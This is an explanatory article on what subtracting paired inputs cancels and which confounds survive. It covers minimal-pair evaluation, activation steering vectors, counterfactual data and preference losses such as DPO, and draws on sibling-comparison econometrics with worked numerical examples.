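# What Subtracting Paired Inputs Removes and Which Spurious Signals Survive

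## What is a paired difference, and where is it used?

In research on language models, a paired difference is some quantity for one member of a pair minus the same quantity for the other. Researchers build the pair so that its members differ in one property, the target attribute, and match in everything else. Subtracting removes what the members have in common, the shared component, and researchers treat what is left as the effect of the target attribute. They use paired differences to test a model's grammar, steer its behaviour by changing its internal activations, build training data with edited examples, and train models on people's preferences between two answers.

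Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, used the sentences "The author laughs" and "The author laugh" to show how one can test whether a language model follows English subject-verb agreement. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to any sequence of words. It works from left to right, using the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. These products get very small, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of "The author laughs" is the log-probability of "The", plus that of "author" after "The", plus that of "laughs" after "The author".

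"The author laugh" has the same first two terms. Subtract one sentence from the other and they are gone, and with them goes the influence of how common the word "author" is, or how often anybody starts a sentence about one. What is left is

log P(laughs | The author) − log P(laugh | The author)

where the bar means "given the words". A positive number counts as a success for the model.

The difference can still include unwanted effects, though. A model could prefer "laughs" or "laugh" merely because that word is more common in the training text. Word frequency is therefore a confound, which is any property besides the target attribute that could produce the measured difference. Marvin and Linzen wrote their pairs with this problem in mind. Where their sentences had two nouns, as in "The farmer near the parents smiles", they used all four combinations of singular and plural, so that a blanket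 preference for singular verbs would help on some pairs and hurt on others.

Word vectors, the lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the text around it, are a well-known older example. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov and colleagues recalled that the vector for "King", minus the one for "Man", plus the one for "Woman", lands closest to the vector for "Queen". Subtracting "Man" from "King" should remove what the two have in common and leave something like royalty, but the remainder may not always be the intended relation. In *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar found that the standard test of such analogies was flawed, though several popular sets of word vectors did encode real regularities. The test doesn't distinguish between a regular step from each country to its own capital and a similar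 direction from countries to cities in general, which can appear even in mismatched pairs such as France and London. A difference meant to isolate "capital of" may therefore partly reflect the general difference between cities and countries.

### Where researchers subtract the numbers themselves

"The author laughs" and its faulty twin are a minimal pair: two sentences, one acceptable and one not, that differ in a single grammatical respect. The quantity of interest is the gap

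log P(acceptable sentence) − log P(unacceptable sentence)

and usually only its sign counts. A model's score is the share of pairs in which the gap is positive.

According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Linzen and colleagues pioneered this kind of evaluation in 2016. They took sentences from Wikipedia and changed the number of the verb. Marvin and Linzen later used templates instead, which gave them about 350,000 pairs and more control over the wording. They objected to perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts unseen text, because it mixes grammar with meaning and stock phrases. Most sentences are also grammatically simple, so a model can score well while handling hard constructions poorly. Calling every sentence above some probability threshold grammatical would not work either. There are infinitely many grammatical sentences and their probabilities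 cannot add up to more than one, so some of them must fall below any threshold.

Often one can compare just the word where the error occurs, as with "laughs". This fails for pairs like "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here", where the sentences differ at the first word but the error appears only at "ever". Marvin and Linzen therefore compared whole sentences. This makes the cancellation less exact, because "have" and "lived" occur in both sentences but follow different words, so the model may give them different probabilities.

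The best-known collection is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*). Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated its 67 sets of 1,000 pairs from templates written by linguists, covering 12 areas of English grammar. The templates sometimes produce silly sentences, such as one about Sam running around some glaciers. Warstadt and colleagues did not consider these a problem, because both members of a pair are equally silly and the silliness should cancel out. But they said that probability can stand in for acceptability only if the pair controls for length and word choice.

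The comparison has changed little since. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) extends it to sets of three noun forms, where the correct form must beat two wrong ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) observed in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that empirical papers had mostly justified the practice briefly and informally. They gave it a proper theory by deriving it from a model in which a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar.

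Steering vectors apply subtraction inside a language model. The model represents each token as a vector of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which adds something to the vector. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, an older and fairly small model, it has 1,600 numbers. If a direction in the space of activations corresponds to friendliness, moving activations along it should make the output friendlier.

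Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, looked for such directions with a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracted one set from the other. They then multiplied the difference by a strength setting and added it to the activations while the model processed another prompt. With the love vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. The method needs no training. But "Love" and "Hate" also differ in how they are used, not only in sentiment, and a single pair gives no way to average out the other differences.

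Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds. Each of their pairs is one multiple-choice question, written out twice with a different answer letter at the end. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. To get a vector for corrigibility, meaning roughly a readiness to accept such changes, they took the activation at the letter "A", subtracted the activation at the letter "B", and did the same for all the other questions:

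steering vector = average over pairs of [activation(question + letter showing the behaviour) − activation(question + letter showing its opposite)]

Both members of a pair contain the same question, so subtracting one from the other should largely remove its topic and wording. Panickssery and colleagues describe the aim as "canceling out other confounding variables". The letter does not cancel within a pair, because one member ends in "A" and the other in "B". This is an unshared difference, meaning an unwanted difference between the two members.

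Averaging differences is still the standard method. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used it in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* to build directions for behaviours drawn from a list of 67. They contrasted prompts that express a behaviour with prompts that suppress it.

### Where a model trains on the pairs

In the remaining two uses, the pairs are training data rather than a means of measuring a difference. Researchers hope a model will learn from whatever differs between the members of each pair.

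*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the worry behind the first of these with a medical example. A research centre trains a classifier to diagnose patients from their records. The records come from several hospitals, which differ in how often they see the disease and in how they write. If one hospital sees many cases and opens every record with the same boilerplate, the boilerplate predicts the disease. The hospital is the confound, and the boilerplate is a spurious cue, a feature the model relies on because it predicts the label (here the diagnosis) in the training data. The classifier does well on records from the same hospitals, but its accuracy drops on records from a new one. A test on data from a different source than the training data is called an out-of-distribution test, and it is the usual way to catch a model that relies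 on such cues.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried to remove the cues by editing. They asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making only the necessary changes. One review called a scene "one of the worst ever" in a sports film and gave 3 stars out of 10; the edited version called it "one of the wildest ever" and gave 8. The researchers then added the edited reviews, with the opposite labels, to the originals. The film part of the project produced 2,440 pairs, and a second part dealt with whether one sentence follows from another. Such data are called counterfactually augmented data, or CAD.

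Suppose that reviews containing "horror" tend to be negative. A classifier may then count the word against a film, though a horror film can be excellent. An editor who turns a negative review positive has no reason to delete "horror", so the word now turns up once with each label. Write +1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one, and tally how often a word goes with each:

(+1) × count in the positive version + (−1) × count in the negative version = count in the positive version − count in the negative version

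For a word that the editor left alone, the difference between the two reviews is zero. Training never subtracts one review from the other. The classifier receives them as separate examples, and the unchanged words cancel only in effect, because the evidence they provide balances out across the data. Kaushik and colleagues then ran out-of-distribution tests on product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.

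With preference data, the subtraction is again explicit, but it happens inside the training objective. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip but fairly easy to say which of two attempts looks better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They used people's choices to train a model to assign scores, then trained the robot or game player to earn high ones. In some of their settings, people found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores.

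For language models the pair is two answers to one prompt, one of which somebody has marked as better, and the scorer is called a reward model. It is usually a language model whose final stage puts out a single number. The formula that connects scores to choices is due to Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

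Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players predicts who will win. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, only the gap matters: scores of 5 and 3 make the same prediction as 105 and 103. Training consists of adjusting the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it fits the data, and for a reward model the loss on one pair is

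−log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

Anything that would raise both scores equally, such as an easy prompt, therefore has no influence on the loss.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put this cancellation to work. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The score of an answer becomes a constant β times the answer's gain, meaning its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. To compute that extra term one would have to sum over every possible answer, which is hopelessly expensive. But both answers have the same prompt, so the term vanishes from the difference, and the loss is simply

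−log σ(β × [gain of the better answer − gain of the worse answer])

In DPO, then, the subtraction does more than clean up a measurement. Without it the method would be impractical.

Preference pairs are also much less closely matched than the others. Neither answer is an edited version of the other, and often they share only the prompt. Lambert gives two replies to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence of plain advice, and the other is long, with headings, lists and a closing rule of thumb. If a rater marks the long reply as better, the pair differs in helpfulness, length and formatting, and nothing in the loss indicates which of these led to the rater's choice.

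Three questions therefore apply to all four uses. Given how the pairs were built, what does subtraction cancel? Which unintended differences between the members of a pair survive it? And which confounds make up a larger share of the difference than they did of the original measurements?

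## What does subtraction cancel exactly?

In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues illustrate a contrast in sentiment with the sentences "This film is wonderful" and "This film is awful". Suppose a researcher runs both through a language model and records something about each, such as a log-probability or an activation. One can write each measurement as a sum of four parts:

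measurement = shared component + target part + unshared part + interaction

Here the shared component comes from the film and the common wording, the target component from the sentiment, and the unshared component from anything else that differs. For instance, "wonderful" is longer than "awful", and the two words may have appeared in different kinds of training text. The interaction is whatever the sum of the other components leaves out. Calling a film frightening is praise if it is a horror film but a complaint if it is for toddlers, so the word can't contribute the same sentiment to both.

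Using one letter for each part, and + and − for the two members of pair number i, this gives

x⁺ᵢ = sᵢ + t⁺ + u⁺ᵢ + k⁺ᵢ

x⁻ᵢ = sᵢ + t⁻ + u⁻ᵢ + k⁻ᵢ

and therefore

x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ = (t⁺ − t⁻) + (u⁺ᵢ − u⁻ᵢ) + (k⁺ᵢ − k⁻ᵢ)

Subtraction is sure to cancel only the shared component s. The result contains the difference the researcher wants, t⁺ − t⁻, plus two leftover terms. A single pair gives the right answer only if those terms are zero or happen to offset each other. When averaging over many pairs, the terms only have to be zero on average, which is easier to arrange.

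The shared component includes only what contributes equally to both measurements. Words after the edit, like "have" and "lived" in Marvin and Linzen's sentences about students, may contribute differently to each. Any such difference is part of the interaction in the equations, so it doesn't cancel.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, use a similar sum for activation differences. Each of their pairs is one prompt with two possible answers, one that fits a personality trait and one that doesn't. The sum has terms for the context, the answer word and the behaviour, and subtraction cancels the context term. They assume this form because the way the pairs are built suggests it, and they call it an ansatz. Their results about the answer word depend on this assumption.

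### A small example

Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, one each for a film's genre, a review's sentiment and the review's length. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and usually none of them represents just one property. An editor has written four pairs of reviews, each with a positive and a negative version, and the positive one is always slightly longer.

| Genre | Positive review | Negative review | Difference |
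|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | (4, 1, 3) | (4, −1, 2) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Comedy | (1, 1, 5) | (1, −1, 4) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Horror | (6, 1, 2) | (6, −1, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Romance | (−3, 1, 6) | (−3, −1, 5) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Average | (2, 1, 4) | (2, −1, 3) | (0, 2, 1) |

Genre varies a lot from row to row, but subtraction removes it from every difference. The average sentiment difference is 2, as it should be. The average length difference is 1, and it would still be 1 with four thousand pairs, because it is the same in every pair. Using (0, 2, 1) as a steering vector would push this imaginary model towards both praise and longer reviews.

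Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, start from the same idealised case, in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus one fixed vector. The average difference then recovers that vector exactly. They also prove that when the differences vary from pair to pair, adding the average difference to all the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. The average difference may still be a poor choice for some pairs.

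This is a good reason to use the average, but it doesn't help with the length problem. The theorem is about turning negative activations into positive ones. In the table, that includes making the review longer, so the optimal vector includes the change in length.

### What pairing changes and what it doesn't

In the bottom row of the table, subtracting the average negative review from the average positive one gives (0, 2, 1), the same as averaging the four differences. This always happens. For n pairs,

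(1/n) Σ (x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ) = (1/n) Σ x⁺ᵢ − (1/n) Σ x⁻ᵢ

where Σ means "add up over all pairs". Both sides add all the positive measurements, subtract all the negative ones and divide by n, and the order of adding makes no difference. The only condition, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues note, is that the matched pairs all get equal weight.

Suppose we shuffle the partners, subtracting the negative comedy review from the positive thriller review, the negative horror review from the positive comedy review, and so on, cycling through the table. The differences are now (3, 2, −1), (−5, 2, 4), (9, 2, −3) and (−7, 2, 4). They look much messier, but their average is still (0, 2, 1).

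For a given set of texts, the pairing has no effect on the estimate. This is true only of averages. A score like *BLiMP*'s, which counts the pairs where the acceptable sentence is more probable, depends on which sentences are paired.

Pairing does change the choice of texts. Without an editor, the researcher might have found positive reviews of the comedy and the romance and negative reviews of the thriller and the horror film. From the table, the difference between those two groups is (−6, 2, 4), so genre counts for three times as much as sentiment. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) illustrates the problem with two students who sat exams from different years, where the one with the better mark may just have had the easier exam.

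Pairing also changes the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary if one repeated the study with a new sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked this out for two language models, A and B, answering the same questions. There each pair consists of two models' scores on one question, rather than one model's reactions to two texts, but the algebra is the same:

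variance of the average difference = (variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. The covariance is positive when both models tend to do well on the same questions and badly on the same ones. In that case, treating the two sets of scores as unrelated omits the covariance term and overstates the error. In Miller's worked example, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and using the pairs cuts the variance by a third. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that pairing lets controlled comparisons detect differences several times smaller. Nguyen and colleagues derived the same covariance term for activations, where topic, formatting and prompt template add to the spread within each group but not to the spread of the paired differences.

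The genre number in the table has a standard error of about 2.8 if one ignores the pairs and zero if one uses them. The paired standard error for length is also zero, but only because the extra length is very consistent across pairs. A small error bar on a paired difference therefore doesn't mean that the confounds are gone.

The paired standard error can be too small if the pairs are not independent. Ten paraphrases of one question give less information than ten different questions, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases. On DROP, a reading test where several questions refer to the same passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 when treating all questions as independent and 1.34 when allowing for the shared passages. The same problem can arise when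 thousands of minimal pairs come from a single template.

### Three ways for a confound to drop out

If a confound is identical within each pair, like genre in the table, and doesn't interact with anything, subtraction removes it from every difference, so one pair is enough.

A difference in length may also be counterbalanced across pairs. Suppose the editor had made the positive review longer for the thriller and the comedy, and the negative review longer for the other two films. Two differences would be (0, 2, 1) and two would be (0, 2, −1), so the average would be (0, 2, 0). The length difference cancels completely only if the balance is exact. If the positive review is longer in 60 per cent of the pairs, a fifth of the length difference remains in the average (60 minus 40 per cent).

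Counterbalancing removes a spurious signal from the average difference but not from the individual differences. In the data that Nguyen and colleagues used, "Yes" and "No" each fit the trait in exactly half of the pairs, so the answer word's contribution cancels in the average. (The same method works for the answer letters in Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice questions.) But when Nguyen and colleagues treated the 700 differences for a trait as points in space, the points formed two clusters of 350, with the same members at all 32 layers of the model. Those clusters will affect any method that uses the variation among the differences rather than their average.

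Finally, a confound may vary at random, favouring neither side. Averaging over more pairs then reduces it, leaving an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. If the length difference is typically 2, in a random direction, averaging four pairs leaves an error of about 1, and averaging 400 pairs leaves an error of about 0.1.

Real unshared differences are often a mixture. Write the one in pair i as u + rᵢ, where u is the same for all pairs and rᵢ is random with an average of zero. Leaving interactions aside,

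average difference = target effect + u + average of the rᵢ

Using more pairs shrinks only the last term. To remove u, the researcher has to change how the pairs are made. Tossing a coin to decide which member of each pair gets the longer wording would turn u into random noise, and giving the longer wording to each side in exactly half the pairs would remove u without adding noise.

### When the effect depends on the topic

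Suppose adding "frightening" to a review raises its sentiment by 2 for a horror film and lowers it by 2 for a toddlers' film. With two pairs of each kind, the average effect is 0. With three horror films and one toddlers' film, it is 1. Neither average matches the effect for any single film. Each correctly describes the edit's average effect across its own mix of films but may not apply to a different mix, and collecting more pairs in the same proportions won't change that.

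With vectors, the direction of the effect can change as well as its size. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* by varying both the prompts and the questions. For each concept, a language model wrote five pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. Applying every pair to 100 questions produced 500 difference vectors per concept. For some concepts, the vectors all pointed in roughly the same direction. For others, the five pairs gave similar directions on any given question, but that shared direction shifted from one question to the next. This is an interaction between the concept and the question, and the average direction may then suit few of the questions.

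Concepts with more of this variation were harder to steer. The correlation between this variation and the best steering score Robertson and colleagues found was −0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in those scores. So interactions matter, but they leave most of the differences in scores unexplained. Robertson and colleagues also argue that even difficult concepts often have a useful single vector, but that finding the right layer and strength for it takes longer.

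An interaction can also involve what the model was already inclined to do. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), each steering vector is an average of 80 differences, always the correct answer minus a wrong one. The vectors still depended on whether the model already leaned towards the correct answer, so subtracting in a consistent order did not guarantee that the subtraction isolated the same thing.

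When effects vary in size, averaging also gives more weight to pairs with longer difference vectors. This doesn't always matter much. In the same study, rescaling all the differences to equal length barely changed the direction of the average.

### Choosing what to subtract

Different baselines cancel different things. So far the second member of each pair has been the opposite of the first. It could also be a neutral sentence, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest pairing "This film is wonderful" with "This film lasts two hours". A third option is to subtract the average activation over a large and varied collection of texts.

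The opposite and the neutral baseline are related by simple arithmetic:

positive − negative = (positive − neutral) + (neutral − negative)

Subtracting the opposite therefore combines a step towards praise with a step away from complaint. ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, makes this point about the vector that Turner and colleagues built from "Love" and "Hate". Activations in models like GPT-2 are not centred on zero. They all share a large common offset, which ojorgensen calls the centre. So, roughly,

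activation for "Love" = love + centre

activation for "Hate" = hate + centre

and the difference is love − hate. The centre is gone, but the vector now includes "less hate" as well as "more love". If hate were exactly the negative of love, these would be the same thing and the vector would just be twice as long. Otherwise the subtraction has brought in a second feature.

Love and hate are both strong feelings, so subtracting a hateful text from a loving one cancels whatever the two share as strong feelings. Subtracting a neutral text would not cancel this. The cancellation helps if the researcher wants to isolate affection in particular, but not if they want emotion in general.

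There is some evidence that this matters in practice. In an earlier paper, *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues tried to strengthen sentiment of either kind in a small model, Gemma-2-2B-IT. The positive-minus-negative vector had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts but only 0.16 on negative ones, where it suppressed the sentiment it was supposed to bring out. With the subtraction reversed, the figures were 0.21 and 0.72. As an alternative they proposed averaging both poles and subtracting neutral sentences:

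½ (positive + negative) − neutral

This would be zero if the positive and negative poles were mirror images around neutral. It isolates only what positive and negative texts share and neutral texts lack.

However, the opposite pole seems to be the better baseline for moving a model from one pole to the other. In *The Geometry of Conceptors*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues added vectors of equal length to the activations of five models and measured how far this shifted the output of a classifier that distinguishes the two poles. Vectors built against the opposite pole shifted it by 0.294 on average, and vectors built against neutral texts by 0.055. This suggests that much of a vector built against neutral texts reflects something other than the contrast between the poles, such as the difference between an opinion and a plain fact. The test somewhat favours the opposite pole as a baseline,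 because the classifier also contrasts the two poles.

Subtracting a general mean is convenient when the wanted feature has no obvious opposite, as with a fantasy story. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, model each activation as a multiple of the wanted feature, plus a constant offset, plus noise. Averaging over many texts with the feature removes the noise if it is independent from text to text and centred on zero. The offset remains, so they estimate it from a sample of ordinary training text and subtract it.

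Subtracting the general mean made a clear difference in a test that steered GPT-J to perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At one layer, it raised accuracy from 29.2 per cent with the plain average to 45.7 per cent, though it did not help at every layer. A centred vector from a set of loving texts also did better than "Love" minus "Hate" at making continuations of toxic comments less toxic. That result is weaker evidence about the choice of baseline, since one vector came from a whole data set and the other from two words.

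*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a narrower general mean, the average activation over 100 unrelated nouns. To get a vector for a word, it subtracts this mean from the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by that word. If the nouns appear in the same prompt, the subtraction also cancels the prompt's wording, but it leaves in everything that sets the word apart from an average noun.

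Sometimes the general collection includes the target texts themselves. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes this as a common fallback when matched texts are not available. It makes less difference than one might expect. If the target texts make up a share p of the collection, then

target mean − overall mean = (1 − p) × (target mean − mean of the rest)

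so the result points in the same direction as if one had subtracted only the other texts, and is merely shorter. The weakness is that nobody has matched the two groups, and any other property that is more common in the target texts remains in the vector.

ojorgensen demonstrated this with stories. He averaged GPT-2-XL's activations over stories in each of three genres and looked up which words each average vector most favoured. Before any subtraction, the lists for fantasy, science fiction and sports were almost identical and began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive", because the common offset drowned out everything else. After he subtracted the general mean, the fantasy list contained "Elven" and "enchantment", but the sports list was still vague, with words like "swirling" and "clenched". The sports texts were stories as well as being about sport, and a general mean cancels only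 what all texts share. When he subtracted the average over stories of various genres instead, the list became "applause", "cheering", "spectators" and "scoreboard". This is anecdotal evidence from one layer of an old model, but it fits the arithmetic: a baseline removes a property only to the extent that the baseline texts have it too.

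## Why can a paired comparison be more biased than an unpaired one?

Economists and epidemiologists have long studied siblings and twins by subtracting one sibling's data from the other's. Suppose they want to know how much an extra year of school adds to earnings. People who stay at school longer also tend to come from richer homes and may be more able, so a comparison of strangers would mix some of the effects of wealth and ability into the estimated effect of school. Comparing two siblings removes the effects of everything they share, including hard-to-measure things such as how their parents brought them up. Comparing identical twins also removes the effects of nearly all their genes.

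In 2012, Frisell, Öberg and Kuja-Halkola showed with algebra and simulations that comparing siblings can increase bias as well as reduce it. The comparison removes confounds that siblings share, but those they don't share bias it more than they would bias a comparison of unrelated people. The paired estimate is always more biased if siblings resemble each other less in the confound than in the exposure, which is the supposed cause under study (here, schooling). Kristensen, Pipper and Hjelmborg (2025), in *Causal interpretation of the sibling comparison*, point out that this refutes the common defence that the method must be an improvement because it "at least" removes the shared confounds.

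### Where the extra bias comes from

Heckman (2023), in *Ability Bias, Errors in Variables and Sibling Methods*, works through the algebra with a simple model:

log earnings = constant + β × schooling + ability + noise

Here β is the true effect of a year of schooling, and ability is the confound. Write S and a for one sibling's schooling and ability, and S′ and a′ for the other's. If one ignores the families and fits a straight line to everybody's schooling and earnings, the slope in a large sample is

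unpaired slope = β + Cov(a, S) / Var(S)

where Cov is the covariance, Var is the variance, and the second term is the bias. For the paired version, one fits the line to the differences between siblings. Its bias is the covariance of the schooling and ability differences, divided by the variance of the schooling difference. Assuming that one could swap the two siblings without changing any variance or covariance, multiplying out gives

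Cov(S − S′, a − a′) = 2 × [Cov(a, S) − Cov(a′, S)]

Var(S − S′) = 2 × [Var(S) − Cov(S, S′)]

and after the twos cancel,

paired slope = β + [Cov(a, S) − Cov(a′, S)] / [Var(S) − Cov(S, S′)]

If both siblings always have the same ability, the top of the fraction is zero and the bias is gone. But suppose ability is wholly unshared, so that one sibling's ability has nothing to do with the other's schooling. Then Cov(a′, S) is zero and the top is the same as in the unpaired formula, while the bottom has shrunk. With ρ for the correlation between the siblings' schooling, the bottom is (1 − ρ) × Var(S), and so

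paired bias = unpaired bias / (1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.8 the paired bias is five times as large as the unpaired bias. If a year of school really adds 0.08 to log earnings (about 8 per cent) and the unpaired slope is 0.10, the paired slope will be 0.18.

Four fifths of the variation in schooling was between families, and the subtraction removed it. In this example, that variation was unrelated to ability, so it was the good evidence. The remaining fifth, which is within families, contains all of the ability bias.

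Most confounds are partly shared. If schooling depends on a person's own ability and on other things unrelated to either sibling's ability, the formula becomes

paired bias = unpaired bias × (1 − c) / (1 − ρ)

where c is the correlation between the siblings' abilities. This matches the condition that Frisell and colleagues gave, since the factor exceeds 1 exactly when c is smaller than ρ. With ρ at 0.8, the paired bias is 2.5 times the unpaired one if c is 0.5, equal to it if c is 0.8, and half of it if c is 0.9.

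The same factor also applies well beyond families. Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, considers holding fixed a variable that affects the outcome only through the exposure. In a linear model, this divides the bias from any remaining confound by 1 minus the share of the exposure's variance that the variable explains. For siblings, the variable is the family and the share is ρ. When two strangers differ by a year of schooling, part of the difference may come from their families and part from their abilities. By Pearl's reasoning, because siblings share a family, more of a year's difference between them must come from ability.

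Of course, families usually affect earnings in other ways too, and that is why people compare siblings in the first place. Pairing then removes one bias and magnifies another. If both biases point the same way and the unshared confound is wholly unshared, the trade is worthwhile only when

shared bias > unshared bias × ρ / (1 − ρ)

so at ρ = 0.8 the shared bias has to be more than four times the unshared one. The estimate can even change sign. With a true effect of 0.02 and an unshared bias of −0.01, the unpaired slope is 0.01 and the paired slope is −0.03. Pearl also shows that non-linear models are less predictable. Holding such a variable fixed sometimes reduces the bias there, and sometimes creates bias where there was none.

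Even identical twins can have confounds they don't share. Bound and Solon (1998), in *Double Trouble*, asked why one twin would stay at school longer than the other, and cited a large literature linking differences in twins' birth weight to differences in both their schooling and their IQ. They concluded that twin studies are open to the same kind of error as ordinary comparisons, though they thought twins could still help to set an upper limit on the value of schooling. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* considers twins who differ in body weight. If one twin is thinner because of a developing disease, thinness will look dangerous, and removing the other sources of variation between the twins could make this bias worse.

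In *Understanding the impact of non-shared unmeasured confounding on the sibling comparison analysis*, Esen, Ehrenstein and colleagues (2023) simulated sibling pairs in which a treatment had no effect but a confound made it appear to have one. This false effect grew as siblings became more alike in whether they received the treatment, and shrank as the treatment became more common. In Danish health data, siblings were most alike in their treatments for chronic diseases, so studies of long-term medication seem most at risk of this bias.

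### Measurement error has the opposite effect

People misreport their schooling. Random error of this kind weakens any estimate of its effect, and it weakens a paired estimate more. Let r be the reliability of the reports, meaning the share of their variance that is real, and now let ρ be the correlation between the siblings' reported schooling. Set the variance of the reports to 1. The errors are independent, so they add nothing to the covariance between siblings, which is simply ρ. The reported difference then has a variance of 2(1 − ρ), of which 2(r − ρ) is real. With no confounding at all,

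unpaired slope = β × r

paired slope = β × (r − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

With r = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the unpaired slope is 80 per cent of the true effect and the paired slope is 60 per cent (0.3 / 0.5). Heckman's more general formula reduces to the same expression when the siblings have equal ability. He explains that the subtraction removes much of the real variation in schooling but leaves the measurement errors.

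Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, used simulations to estimate how often this would mislead researchers. In their main set of simulated populations, the exposure affected the outcome with a true coefficient of 0.3, and there was no confounding. They drew 500 samples for each setting, with 500, 2,000 or 5,000 sibling pairs per sample. They varied the reliability of the exposure from 1 down to 0.6 and the observed correlation between siblings from 0.2 to 0.6. The outcome was an answer on a five-point questionnaire scale.

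With perfect reliability, the paired and unpaired methods both recovered the 0.3. When the reliability and the observed correlation between siblings' exposures were both 0.6, the paired estimate was zero, as the formula implies. The correlation between the siblings' true exposures is the observed correlation divided by the reliability, or 0.6/0.6 = 1, so their true exposures don't differ and every reported difference is an error.

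When an effect is smaller within families, researchers often attribute the difference to confounding by family characteristics. They can check this by adding the family's average exposure to the regression and seeing whether it predicts the outcome. In these simulations the average's true coefficient was always zero. But two siblings' errors partly offset each other in the average, so it picks up some of the effect that the noisier individual reports miss. With a reliability of 0.7, a correlation of 0.4 and 2,000 pairs, about 90 per cent of samples gave a p-value below 0.05, when only 5 per cent should have. Stricter thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 still gave false findings of family confounding in about 60 and 30 per cent of samples. Larger samples make false findings more likely because they estimate the spurious coefficient more precisely.

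Identical twins are a particularly hard case because they are so alike. Gustavson and colleagues ran extra simulations with correlations up to 0.9. Even with a reliability of 0.9, a correlation of 0.8 led to false findings in about 80 per cent of samples at the 0.05 threshold. Error in the outcome caused fewer problems because it weakened the paired and unpaired estimates equally, so it gave no false sign of confounding.

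Correcting a twin comparison for error in the exposure also magnifies any bias from differences in ability between the twins. In the example with r = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the correction divides the slope by 0.6, which makes any ability bias in it two thirds larger. *Biases in Twin Estimates of the Return to Schooling* (1994) reports that Ashenfelter and Krueger compared twins, corrected for misreported schooling, and found a surprisingly high return, with each year of school raising earnings by about 13 to 16 per cent. That estimate could reflect differences in ability.

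### Four meanings of "amplify"

People who say that subtraction amplifies a confound can mean different things. Suppose again that a model's activations have three numbers, for a review's genre, sentiment and length. Two unmatched groups of reviews differ by (−6, 2, 1) on average, and a set of matched pairs differs by (0, 2, 1).

The length difference is 1 in both the unpaired and paired comparisons, but its share of the vector's squared norm rises from 1/41 (about 2 per cent) to 1/5 (20 per cent) because pairing removes the genre difference. Length is therefore more prominent in the paired vector, though the estimate of the length difference is no worse.

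Pairing can increase the bias in an estimated coefficient when it leaves only a small difference in the exposure, because the estimate divides by that difference. This happens in sibling comparisons. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for each unit of an answer's quality and 0.01 for each extra word. If two answers differ by 4 units of quality and 100 words, their scores differ by 5 points, or 1.25 per unit of quality. If they differ by 1 unit and the same 100 words, their scores differ by 2 points per unit. The bias rises from 0.25 to 1, although the effect of length is the same. A plain average of differences isn't divided by the difference in exposure, so its bias can't grow in this way.

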